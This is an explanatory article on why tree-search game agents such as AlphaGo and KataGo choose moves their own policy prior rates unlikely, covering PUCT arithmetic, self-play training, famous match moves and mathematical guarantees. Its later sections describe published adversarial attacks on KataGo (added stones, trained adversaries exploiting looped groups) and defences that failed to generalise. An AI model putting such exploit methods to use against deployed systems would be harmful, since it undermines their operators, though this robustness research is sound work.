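# Planning agents that choose actions their own models rate as unlikely: causes and predictability

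## How a planner comes to act against its own probabilities

In a March 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the computer program AlphaGo played a move with a probability of one in ten thousand, according to *AlphaGo*, a page on the program by its developer, Google DeepMind.

AlphaGo is a planning agent, a program that examines possible futures before it acts. Many such agents pair a model, usually a neural network, with a search procedure. Before the search begins, the model gives each available action a probability. These probabilities are called the policy prior. The search then simulates actions, and its result determines what the agent does. That result can differ from the policy prior, so the agent sometimes takes an action that the policy prior rates as unlikely, which is called a low-prior move. This is not a contradiction, because the policy prior comes from a single pass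 through the network, while the search may have followed an action through thousands of continuations.

Go shows why designers want both parts. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of it than the other. A position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can check every continuation. AlphaGo, which Silver, Huang and colleagues introduced in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, used one network to narrow the search to moves worth examining and another to judge positions without playing them out. This judgement is the value estimate, a prediction of the final result from a position or after an action.

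Assessing a move with a low prior probability requires knowing what that probability was meant to predict and how the search overrode it.

### Four things called "the model's probabilities"

AlphaGo's policy prior was a forecast of human moves. Silver and colleagues trained a 13-layer network on about 28 million positions from the KGS Go Server, an online Go club, adjusting it to raise the probability of the move the human made in each position. On positions held back from training, it predicted the human move 57.0% of the time. A probability of one in ten thousand from such a network means that strong players on the server hardly ever make that move in similar positions, but the move may still win.

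The same team also had a stronger network, which they had improved by having it play against earlier versions of itself. It won more than 80% of its games against the human-imitating network, but the human-imitating network worked better inside the search. Silver and colleagues presumed this was because humans pick a varied set of promising moves, whereas training for wins concentrates on a single best one. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) says more loosely that AlphaGo learned its model of plausible moves from human games and then from self-play. In the original paper, the search took its priors from the human-imitating network.

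AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained its network to predict the moves that the program's own search would select. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero. A low probability here means that searches in similar positions seldom settled on the move, and any match with human habits is coincidental. In tests on professional games, AlphaGo Zero's smaller network picked the professional's move in 49.0% of positions and its larger network in 51.3%, compared with 54.3% for a network of the smaller size that had learned from human play. So a grandmaster may find AlphaZero's low-prior moves ordinary and be astonished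 by moves that had a high prior.

Other planners predict how the world will respond to their actions. *Planning and Learning Using Adaptive Entropy Tree Search* (Kozakowski, Pacek and Miłoś, 2021) writes the probability that the agent takes action a in state s as π(a|s), and the probability that state s′ follows that action as P(s′|s,a). In Go, the rules determine what follows from a move, and *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) notes that tree search has traditionally relied on an exact model of this kind. MuZero, a later DeepMind system, searches with a learned world model, a network that predicts what follows from an action and is used in place of known rules. When a world model assigns probabilities to outcomes, a low probability means that an outcome is unlikely to follow an action, not that the agent is unlikely to choose the action. For example, a surgeon may reasonably perform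 a routine operation that has a one in ten thousand risk of death.

The world's response also includes an opponent's reply, although AlphaGo's search had no separate model of the opponent and used the same networks for both sides. In an informal game, the European champion Fan Hui answered one of AlphaGo's moves with a different reply from the one its search predicted. He said afterwards that he preferred the predicted reply.

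Finally, a model can forecast the agent's own later actions. These forecasts are easy to miss because they are often part of a value estimate. AlphaGo's value network learned from games that the self-play-trained policy network had played against itself, so its estimate for a position assumed that both sides would continue to play like that network. AlphaGo itself played differently because it ran a new search at every turn. A model can also make the forecast explicitly. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) gave his open-source program KataGo an extra output that predicts the opponent's next reply, purely to aid training, and remarked that a system acting alone could predict its own future actions in the same way. A low probability in such a forecast is a stronger reason to reject a plan than a single move, because a sacrifice that works only if the agent finds an improbable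 follow-up is of little use to an agent that will not find it.

### Monte Carlo tree search, step by step

These systems use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible futures one simulation at a time. The root is the current position, each branch is an action, and each node is the position that the action leads to. The search budget is the number of simulations or seconds the agent may use before it must act. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a simulation into four phases.

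1. Selection. Starting at the root, the program follows branches down the tree, choosing one at each node by a fixed rule, until it reaches the edge of what it has already built.
2. Expansion. It adds the new position to the tree. The network supplies a policy prior for the moves available there.
3. Evaluation. It estimates who will win from the new position.
4. Backup. It carries that estimate back up the path, raising the visit count of every action on the way by one and updating each action's average value.

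Evaluation has changed the most. Early programs played random or nearly random moves to the end of the game and recorded the winner. AlphaGo mixed the result of one such playout with its value network's estimate, and an equal mixture did best in tests. AlphaGo Zero dropped the playouts and used only a network's estimate.

The rule in the selection phase is where the policy prior and the value estimate meet. The AlphaGo family uses a formula known as PUCT, and at each node the program picks the action a with the highest score:

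score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a), the action's estimated value, is the average of the evaluations from all simulations that passed through it. It ranges from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to +1 (a certain win). P(a) is the policy prior. The visit count n(a) is the number of simulations that have gone through the action, and N is the total for all actions at that node. The designers choose the constant c, which sets the weight of the second term; Wu used 1.1 in KataGo. The second term is an exploration bonus that starts out proportional to the prior, shrinks each time the program visits the action, and grows slowly while it visits other actions.

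To illustrate the rule, suppose a position has three moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Let c be 1, start every unvisited move with a value of 0, as in AlphaGo Zero, and break ties in favor of the higher prior. The evaluations in the last column are invented.

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move tried | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | −0.2 |
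| 2 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.05 | B | −0.4 |
| 3 | 0.29 | −0.22 | 0.07 | A | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.00 | −0.18 | 0.09 | C | +0.6 |

In the second simulation, for example, A scores −0.2 + 0.70 × √1 / 2 = 0.15, while B, still unvisited, scores 0 + 0.25 × √1 / 1 = 0.25, so the search picks B. The third simulation returns to A and reaches a bad position one move deeper, which lowers A's average to −0.4. C, which has a 5% prior, gets its first visit only after this.

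If the budget ends after four simulations, the program plays A. The usual final rule is to play the most visited move, and A has two visits against one each for B and C, even though C now has much the best value estimate. Silver and colleagues chose visit count for AlphaGo because it is less sensitive to outliers than the value estimate, and C's +0.6 rests on one evaluation. AlphaGo also extended the search when the most visited move and the highest-valued move differed. If the program continues and C's evaluations stay at +0.6, C takes every simulation from the fifth to the nineteenth. The visit counts for A, B and C are then 2, 1 and 16, and the program plays C despite its prior of one in twenty. The agent stops following its prior once it has six or more simulations, although the position and the network are the same as they were at four.

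Even C's first visit happened only because the example starts unvisited moves at 0. KataGo starts them somewhat below the average value of the position they are played from, and the deduction grows with the total prior probability of the moves already explored. In the example, if the position averages −0.4, C would score about −0.51 in the fourth simulation, and the visit would go to A. (KataGo suspends the deduction at the root when it adds exploration noise in training, but C would still lose out.) A search artefact is a choice that results from how the search works or where it stops, rather than from the action's real merit. In the example, the search might never try a good move, or it might play a bad one because its budget ran out before it found the refutation.

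A move with a prior of one in ten thousand is much harder for the search to reach. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move in training. With c at 1, the exploration bonus of an untried move after 1,600 simulations is 0.0001 × 40, or 0.004, so the search never visits the move if even one rival keeps a value clearly above zero. Against a rival whose value stays at +0.3, the first visit would take about nine million simulations. These figures do not transfer directly to the match with Lee Sedol, because the original AlphaGo rescaled its priors before use and spread its search over many machines, but they show that a very low prior is an obstacle. When a move overcomes it in actual play, the reason is usually that the likelier moves looked bad or the search was very long.

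Wu points out that when all the value estimates are the same, visits under PUCT fall roughly in proportion to the prior. When an agent's visit counts differ sharply from its policy prior, differences in estimated value are therefore the first cause to check, although noise and starting conventions can also shift the counts.

### Training the prior on the search's results

In AlphaGo the gap between the policy prior and the search had no further use, because the prior remained a forecast of human moves. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero turned the gap into the lesson. The program plays against itself, running a search at each turn, and stores three things: the position, the share of visits that each move received, and who eventually won. The training procedure then adjusts the network to reduce

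(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the actual result of the game and v the network's value estimate, so the first term pulls the estimate towards what happened. In the second term π(a) is a move's share of the visits and p(a) its probability under the network. That term is smallest when the two match. After nineteen simulations of the three-move example, the targets would be 0.11, 0.05 and 0.84, and training would push the network's 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 in that direction. The next search in a similar position would begin with C near the top.

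The standard measure of such a gap is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. For distributions x and y, it is the sum over all actions of x(a) log(x(a)/y(a)). If the search splits its visits evenly between two actions whose prior probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence of the search from the prior, using natural logarithms, is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If the prior had given the second action a probability of one in ten thousand, the divergence would be 3.91. The order of the distributions matters. With the prior as x and the search as y, the two results are 0.37 and 0.69, because the formula now weights the second action by its small prior probability. Reducing the second term of AlphaZero's training formula is equivalent to reducing the divergence of the search from the prior, since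 the two differ only by a quantity that the network cannot change.

The search's choices are good training targets for the network because they are usually better than the network's own. Silver and colleagues entered the fully trained AlphaGo Zero in a tournament both with its search and as a bare network that played its most probable move. After 40 days of training and 29 million games of self-play, the complete program had an Elo rating of 5,185 and the bare network 3,055. A lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 75% of games. Training moves the prior toward the search's choices, but even a finished program plays much better when the search can override the network's preferred move. Kozakowski and colleagues make the same point about value estimates in a related system, where the planner's estimates are typically more accurate than the network's and the network learns from the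 difference.

Wu observes that a search with few simulations seldom strays far from the policy prior, so training on its results hardly improves the prior. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) points out that training can raise an action's prior only if the search has sampled that action at least once. A good move with a tiny prior may get no visits, in which case its training target is zero and its prior stays low.

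To break this circle, AlphaGo Zero mixes random noise into the prior at the root during self-play, using three parts prior to one part noise. If the noise gives a move 0.2, a prior of 0.0001 rises to about 0.05 for that search. Wu found in informal tests that this was not always enough, because a good move may look bad at its first evaluation and then get no further visits. KataGo therefore forces a minimum number of simulations on any root move that has received one. With 600 simulations and a noised prior of 0.05, the minimum is about eight. Most of these moves are bad, so before training, KataGo subtracts the forced visits from the record unless the move has turned out well. Otherwise, the network would learn to predict some visits that reflect the exploration scheme rather than the quality of the move.

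### Three senses of "behaves as intended"

Whether a low-prior move counts as the agent behaving as intended depends on which of three things one means by the phrase.

One is that the action serves the stated objective. AlphaGo Zero's objective is to win, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, whatever the margin. A move that gives up several points to make a narrow win safer serves that objective, even if it looks wasteful to a player who counts territory. Neither the policy prior nor the agent's own value estimate can establish whether a move serves the objective, since the value estimate is only evidence about the true outcome. In the three-move example, C's +0.6 could be a mistake by the network.

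An action can also be predictable in the sense that people can foresee it without running the program. A prior that forecasts human moves is fairly direct evidence of this, because few spectators will expect a move that strong players would choose once in ten thousand times. A prior trained on search results has no such link to what people expect. A predictable move can still be a poor one. Someone who knew that the planner in the example had only four simulations could guess that it would play A, because short searches tend to follow the prior. The guess would be right, even though A was a poor choice by the planner's own estimates.

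The remaining sense is that people can predict the result. AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0, and AlphaZero did not lose any of its 100 games against Stockfish, then a champion chess program. After the first dozen games, a spectator could have bet confidently on the rest without knowing where the next stone or piece would go. A result can also be predictable when an agent fails to meet its objective. The original AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, so those programs' losses were as easy to predict as AlphaGo's wins.

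## Go programs in matches and under deliberate attack

AlphaGo's one-in-ten-thousand move came on 10 March 2016 in Seoul, as the 37th move of its second game against Lee Sedol, which AlphaGo won. Playing Black, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above a white stone on the fourth line, which players call a shoulder hit. A shoulder hit against a stone on the third line is routine, but one against a stone on the fourth line lets the opponent build territory along that line, and professionals generally thought this too much to give away. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake.

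### What the odds on move 37 measured

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, said the odds were the chance that a human player would choose the move. Popular accounts often treat them instead as AlphaGo's forecast of its own play.

Silver's explanation fits what DeepMind has published about the program's training. The 2016 paper describes the version that beat Fan Hui in October 2015, whose search took its policy prior from a network that imitated human players. Lee Sedol faced a later version, and Silver and colleagues list the differences in the AlphaGo Zero paper. The later version had larger networks, trained for longer, and ran on faster chips. Its value network learned from fast games that AlphaGo played against itself, whereas the earlier one learned from games that the policy network played against itself without search. They list no change in the games from which the policy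 network learned, and they describe the two versions as similar in most regards. The prior behind move 37 was therefore very probably still a forecast of human moves.

The prior of one in ten thousand for move 37 measures how unusual the move would be for a human player. It came from a network that was trained to imitate humans and was not trained on the moves AlphaGo's search chose. If AlphaGo had searched the same position ten times, it might have played move 37 every time, and the prior would have been the same. A forecast of AlphaGo's own move would therefore have to take its search into account.

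The new value network may help explain why such an unlikely move looked so good. Unlike the prior, it learned from games in which AlphaGo itself chose the moves, so it could come to rate a position highly because of continuations that a human-imitating network would rarely suggest.

### Move 78 and the neglected reply

Three days later, in the fourth game, Lee Sedol was behind when he played move 78, wedging a white stone between two black ones near the center of the board. DeepMind gave it the same odds, one in ten thousand, but this time the unlikely move was an opponent's reply.

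AlphaGo's search uses the same prior for both sides, so it gives a reply with such a low probability few simulations or none. When AlphaGo misses a good move of its own, it loses an opportunity but still plays a move it has examined. Missing a good reply makes the value estimate for its own move too high, because that estimate averages only the replies that the search visited. Suppose that 1,000 simulations all go to two replies that leave AlphaGo at +0.4, and that a third, unvisited reply would leave it at −0.5. The search estimates the move's value at +0.4, but its real value against best play is −0.5. When the opponent plays the third reply, the program has almost no earlier analysis of the position to build on.

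This explains why AlphaGo allowed the position, but not what it did next. AlphaGo chose its reply, move 79, using a new search that began after Lee had played, so the prior probability of Lee's move no longer mattered. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wrote during the game that move 79 was the mistake. He reported that AlphaGo's value estimate was about 70% at that point and fell sharply only around move 87. AlphaGo was therefore misjudging the positions it did examine for several moves. Professionals who studied the game afterwards concluded that a correct reply would have defeated move 78. The move worked because AlphaGo responded badly, and its low prior was not evidence that it was stronger than it looked.

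After the collapse AlphaGo played a series of moves that amateurs could recognize as poor, and it resigned after move 180.

### Slack moves and desperate ones

When AlphaGo was ahead, it often played moves that gave up points for no visible return. Commentators called these moves slack. They follow from an objective that rewards winning regardless of the margin. If one move has a 95% chance of winning by half a point and another has a 90% chance of winning by twenty points, a program with this objective should play the first.

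Human players prefer a larger lead partly as insurance against their own later mistakes. A program has a similar reason to prefer one if its value estimates are unreliable. An error of five percentage points would erase the difference between the two moves in the example and make the twenty-point lead the safer choice. A slack move therefore improves the chance of winning only to the extent that the estimate behind it is accurate. In the fourth game, AlphaGo's estimate was badly wrong for several moves.

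The same objective helps explain the poor moves after the collapse. When every move almost certainly loses, all the value estimates lie close to −1, and the program gains nothing by losing narrowly. It then chooses between moves by small differences in the remaining chance of winning, even if that chance depends on the opponent missing something obvious. AlphaGo's evaluation may have exaggerated such chances. In the version that Silver and colleagues described in 2016, half of each evaluation came from a quick playout by a simple pattern-based player, which predicted the human move in only 24.2% of test positions. A player that weak often fails to answer a threat, so a threat that Lee Sedol would answer at once could win some of the playouts and be rated above a quiet move.

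### From famous moves to average strength

Neither move can show whether low-prior moves are usually good. People remember both because they were strange and because of how the games turned out, and nobody has compared them with a random sample of AlphaGo's low-prior moves. AlphaGo won four of the five games, so it might well have won the second with an ordinary 37th move, but nobody can replay the position under the same conditions to find out.

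Comparing AlphaGo Zero with and without its search gives better evidence, because both versions use the same network. The version with search was rated 2,130 Elo points higher. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated d points below an opponent is expected to win a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)) of games, so the network alone would win about one game in 200,000. This rate is an extrapolation, since no one played enough games to observe it directly.

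In the same tournament, with five seconds per move for every program, Silver and colleagues rated the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui at 3,144, the version that beat Lee Sedol at 3,739 and a later one, AlphaGo Master, at 4,858. The bare network, at 3,055, was roughly as strong as the version that beat Fan Hui. Adding search raised the network's rating by more than the difference between that version and AlphaGo Master.

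The search's departures from the network's preferred move therefore greatly improve play on balance, but many individual ones could still be harmful. Ratings also rely on strength being transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. An opponent that specializes in exploiting one weakness can break this pattern, and later researchers set out to build such opponents.

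### Misleading a search with two stones

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, altered Go positions to make KataGo err. They started with a position from a game record in which the program chose a good move, and added one or two stones that should make no difference, usually inside territory that one player already controlled. They then searched for cases where the program switched to a clearly losing move.

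Lan and colleagues had to make sure that the added stones were meaningless. They used a strong program with 800 simulations as an examiner, and accepted an added stone only if it changed the examiner's estimate of the winning chances by no more than a small threshold, compared with passing. The examiner could also misjudge the altered position, so the researchers had it evaluate that position after the move that had been best in the original one.

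Adding two stones to a position misled networks playing without search in more than 90% of cases. KataGo, using 50 simulations per move, played a losing move in at least one altered position from 58% of the AlphaGo Zero self-play games tested. Amateur players who checked the examples agreed in 90% of them that the program's move was obviously inferior.

In one example, Black can capture a group of white stones with a single move, and KataGo finds it. After Lan and colleagues add two stones far from the fight, KataGo plays elsewhere to save four black stones and gives up much more territory. They trace the error to KataGo's policy prior, which predicts the moves its search will choose. In the altered position, the network wrongly gives the capturing move a prior so low that 50 simulations are too few to reveal the move's value.

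KataGo's developers had found near-zero priors for the best move in famous Go problems with brilliant solutions. Lan and colleagues note this but do not count those problems as adversarial examples, because most humans also find the solutions hard. In their own examples, a beginner can see the right move.

One objection to the altered positions is that they could not arise in a game. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo's network also receives the recent moves as input, and the altered record implies that KataGo itself has just chosen a seemingly poor move. An attacker who could force KataGo to play a particular move could more easily force it to resign. Wang and colleagues therefore allowed their attacker only to play legal moves from the start of the game.

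### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues' adversary is also a planning agent, with a network and a tree search. It trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, using data only from its own turns so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

They also changed the search so that the adversary used its own network on its own turns and sampled from KataGo's policy prior on KataGo's turns. This models KataGo as a player that does not search. A program in self-play can use one network for both sides because its opponent is a copy of itself. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo without search, moved to stronger ones as the adversary won more often, and ended against the strongest version at 131,072 simulations per move.

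The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's bare network. It secured one corner and scattered stones through the rest of the board. KataGo then passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. Under the computer rules, KataGo received no points for areas that still contained enemy stones, even stones it could easily have captured. KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5% as it passed. Lan and colleagues objected that people do not normally score a game this way, and that on a realistic count KataGo had won. The attack failed once KataGo used 32 simulations.

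Wang and colleagues blocked the trick with a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, then trained a second adversary. It found a different weakness, to which the objection about scoring does not apply. The adversary leads KataGo to form a large group of stones in a closed loop, then surrounds and captures the group. The attack also works against KataGo without the passing rule.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
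|---|---|---|
| None (bare network) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is stronger than any human at a little over 128 simulations. At ten million, one move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The last two rows are based on 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance. The ten-million-simulation games also ran on 1,024 parallel search threads, which tends to weaken play at a given number of simulations.

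The adversary does not play Go well. It earned a novice rank over more than 2,300 games against the public on the KGS server, and a co-author of the paper who was new to Go beat it. The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo would beat that co-author, so playing strength here is not transitive, which a rating cannot show.

### Why the loop deceives the network

In Go, a group of stones stays on the board as long as it has a liberty, an empty point next to it. Wu suggested that when a group forms a loop, information passing through the network travels around it without a record of where it has been. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. Such groups are rare in ordinary games, so self-play gave KataGo few chances to correct the error.

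Wang and colleagues tested part of this idea by changing one stone in a position from a real game. The change broke the loop but shifted the score by no more than one point, and it did not alter the best moves or any group's chances of survival. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently. Within the network, the clearest differences appeared in a few channels of the 26th layer, and further training on looped groups changed the same channels. These results tie the error to the loop, but they do not prove that repeated counting is the mechanism.

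In one game, KataGo ran 1,600 simulations per move and put its winning chances above 90% before the tenth move. The adversary then spent more than 100 moves surrounding the looped group. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the group with moves that someone with a few months' experience might find. In games of this type, its estimate usually stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often just one move before, and then collapses. A spectator who knows the weakness can predict the result much better than KataGo's value estimate does.

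Humans can also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 against the strongest KataGo-based program available on KGS. He beat it again after giving it nine extra stones at the start, though a professional with that advantage would almost never lose. He also beat KataGo and the program Leela Zero when each ran 100,000 simulations per move. Other players have since repeated the attack on several more programs, including ELF OpenGo and Tencent's FineArt. The adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. The general idea of the attack evidently works against other programs better than the adversary's particular moves do.

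The adversary models KataGo as an opponent that does not search, so it can delay capturing the looped group because it wrongly expects KataGo to leave the group undefended. In four of ten lost games that the researchers examined, the adversary could have captured the group but let KataGo save it, and the poor model was responsible in some of these. The researchers then took five positions in which the adversary had missed a win against KataGo playing with a million simulations, and gave the adversary a model of KataGo that did search. It found the right move in all five. The modelled KataGo needed only ten simulations for this in two positions, and 100,000 in one.

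### Three attempts at a defence

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training or a new network design could remove the weakness. There was reason to be hopeful, because Go offers an attacker only a limited set of legal moves and an expert can teach a novice to avoid the looped-group trap.

Wu introduced the first defence in December 2022, when KataGo began starting a small share of its self-play games from hand-written positions with looped groups. The share was 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, apart from occasional games against the network playing without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against a May 2023 KataGo network. It won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations and 17.5% at 100,000, although the second figure comes from only 40 games.

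Tseng and colleagues repeated this contest with networks that had received more than twice as much of the special training. Further training produced new loop attacks, one of which used a larger, more oblong group. They also found an attack without a loop, in which KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. The rules forbid KataGo from recapturing because that would repeat an earlier board position, and this lets the adversary revive a group that had seemed dead. The mistake is odd because KataGo's network receives the forbidden points as part of its input, and the sacrifice would gain nothing even if the recapture were legal.

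For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until it could beat that adversary. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. By the end, KataGo beat every earlier adversary with only 16 simulations per move, but the final adversary still beat KataGo in a large share of games. A separate adversary that had not trained against any of the intermediate versions also succeeded at low search budgets, using less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program.

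The third defence changed the type of network. KataGo and probably most of its rivals use convolutional networks, which process the board in small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that this local processing might fail on large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a program on a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. At 32,768 simulations it played at about the level of top humans, and it won two of three games against professionals. But it still misjudged loops, and even the original adversary, which had not been trained against the new program, won 2.5% of their games when the program used 512 simulations.

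| Defence | Attack | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped positions in training (December 2023 network) | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Looped positions in training (December 2023 network) | New loop attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Looped positions in training (May 2024 network) | Larger loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
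| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained loop attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Both defensive training methods protected well against attacks that the program had already met, and new attacks generally took more computation to find or won less often. But the protection did not carry over to variations that a human would treat as the same problem. For example, a defended program could fail when a loop had a different arrangement of stones inside it.

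The vision transformer result makes convolution an unlikely cause, though Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or some other design would succeed. They suspect self-play, because an agent whose only opponent shares its strengths and errors may never meet the positions that would correct its judgement. In AlphaZero-style programs, the policy prior and the value estimate can then go wrong together, since both learn from games in which neither side tries the attack. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a more varied population of opponents, or updating the program while the attacker is still learning, might help.

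### Whether more search cured the errors

More search prevented or reduced some of these errors. The passing trick stopped working at 32 simulations, and the separate adversary's win rate against the second defence fell from 81% to 4% when the defender's search budget rose from 512 to 4,096 simulations. The two-stone gift also worked less well at large budgets. The loop attacks kept working at higher budgets, and their decline is harder to interpret.

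The adversary's win rate could fall as KataGo searches longer even if search does not improve KataGo's judgement of loops. A longer search also makes KataGo less like the non-searching player in the adversary's model, so the adversary may attack less accurately. KataGo may also form fewer loops without understanding them any better. Wang and colleagues excluded both effects by testing fixed positions. They took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 simulations to an early version of the adversary, found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won, and ran longer searches from there.

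KataGo chose a correct move in two of the ten positions at 5,000 simulations, in five at 50,000 and in eight at 500,000. In one position, though, it chose a correct move at 50,000 simulations, an inconclusive one at 100,000 and a correct one again at 250,000.

A better-trained adversary partly cancelled this gain by setting traps that took more moves to play out. Wang and colleagues compared 25 wins against KataGo at 1,600 simulations with 25 wins against KataGo at ten million, and counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to win and the earliest possible capture. The average rose from 6.4 to 8.4 moves, a difference that chance would produce in only about 1.4% of such comparisons. The extra moves matter because the network evaluates a doomed loop as safe until the capture is close. The search must therefore reach positions near the capture to detect the danger, and two more moves can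 multiply the number of continuations it has to examine.

The search can fail on a long plan even without a trained opponent. The same researchers built a position in which Black wins by following a simple rule. If White plays between two of Black's separate groups, Black connects them; otherwise, Black connects any two. A human can follow this rule to the end, but when KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games. According to the researchers, missing one connection at any point is enough to lose.

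In their most demanding test, Wang and colleagues used five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million simulations per move. Each position still had a winning move, but KataGo chose a losing move in all five even with one billion simulations, roughly a hundred times as many as programs use in typical computer tournaments.

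## What mathematical analysis guarantees

KataGo's failure after a billion simulations is consistent with the theorems showing that tree search eventually chooses the best move, because those theorems assume correct evaluations and set no limit on the number of simulations. Mathematical analysis also shows how long a search can take to reach a move that the policy prior rates as unlikely.

In this section, the policy prior is a fixed list of probabilities, and the results are the same whether a network learned those probabilities from human moves or from earlier searches. The search uses the exact rules except where a learned world model is mentioned.

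### Search as a trade-off between value and prior

According to *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, AlphaZero's visit counts approximate the answer to a separate problem that has an exact solution. The problem is to find the distribution y over the k available actions that maximises

Σ y(a) q(a) − λ · KL(prior, y), where λ = c√N / (k + N).

The sum is the average value estimate of an action drawn from y. The other term is a penalty for differing from the prior, and λ sets its weight. As in the PUCT rule, N is the number of simulations so far and c is the designers' constant. Once N is much larger than k, λ is close to c/√N, so running a hundred times as many simulations reduces the penalty's weight to about a tenth.

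To solve the problem, consider adding a little probability to one action. The KL divergence here is Σ P(a) log(P(a)/y(a)), so the objective rises at the rate q(a) + λP(a)/y(a). At the maximum this rate must be the same for every action, because otherwise shifting probability from an action with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would raise the total. If α is the common rate, rearranging gives

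y(a) = λ · P(a) / (α − q(a)).

The probabilities must add up to one, which fixes α above the best value estimate by at most λ. Each action's probability is its prior times λ, divided by the difference between α and the action's estimated value. As the search budget grows, λ shrinks and α approaches the best value. An action whose value is below the best by some gap then has a probability of roughly λP(a)/gap, which shrinks towards zero, and the best action takes the rest. The prior therefore affects the choice less in longer searches. If the best action has a tiny prior, it takes longer to dominate, but it eventually does unless its prior is exactly zero.

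When an action's share of the visits replaces y(a), with one extra visit counted for every action so that no share is zero, λP(a)/y(a) becomes c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)), which is PUCT's exploration bonus. The PUCT score is therefore the rate in the derivation, so each simulation goes to the action where one more visit raises the objective fastest. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, describe y as the distribution that makes all the PUCT scores equal. They illustrate the search's behavior with two slot machines that pay out with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The search never abandons the worse machine, but that machine's share of the simulations falls in proportion to 1/√N.

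If the target y stayed constant, each action's visit share would be within (k − 1)/(k + N) of its value in y, or about one in ten thousand for two actions and 10,000 simulations. In a real search, y changes because the search keeps updating its value estimates, and the visit shares can lag far behind.

### A prior of one in ten thousand, worked through

Suppose a position has two moves. The likely move has a prior of 0.9999 and a value of 0.50, and the unlikely move has a prior of 0.0001 and a value of 0.55. Let c be 1, and assume that unvisited moves start at 0.50 and that every evaluation returns a move's true value.

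At first both moves have a value of 0.50, so the search chooses between them by their bonuses alone. After N simulations of the likely move, its bonus is 0.9999 × √N / (1 + N), while the bonus of the unlikely move is 0.0001 × √N. The unlikely move has the larger bonus once 1 + N exceeds 9,999. If ties go to the likely move, the search first tries the unlikely one on simulation 10,000.

That visit reveals that the unlikely move's value is 0.55. Its score is now 0.55 + 0.0001 × 100 / 2 = 0.555, and the likely move's score is 0.50 + 0.9999 × 100 / 10,000 = 0.510. The search then chooses the unlikely move in every simulation until the likely move's bonus has grown to 0.05, just after simulation 250,000. The unlikely move has the most visits from simulation 19,999 onward.

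| Simulations | Visits to likely move | Visits to unlikely move | Move played | Unlikely move's share in the exact solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,999 | 9,999 | 0 | Likely | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 9,999 | 1 | Likely | 80% |
| 15,000 | 9,999 | 5,001 | Likely | 84% |
| 25,000 | 9,999 | 15,001 | Unlikely | 87% |
| 250,000 | 9,999 | 240,001 | Unlikely | 96% |

The same network in the same position therefore plays one move with a budget of 15,000 simulations and the other with 25,000. Someone who knew the prior, the values and the budget could predict both choices exactly, but the search takes 10,000 simulations to determine the value of the unlikely move.

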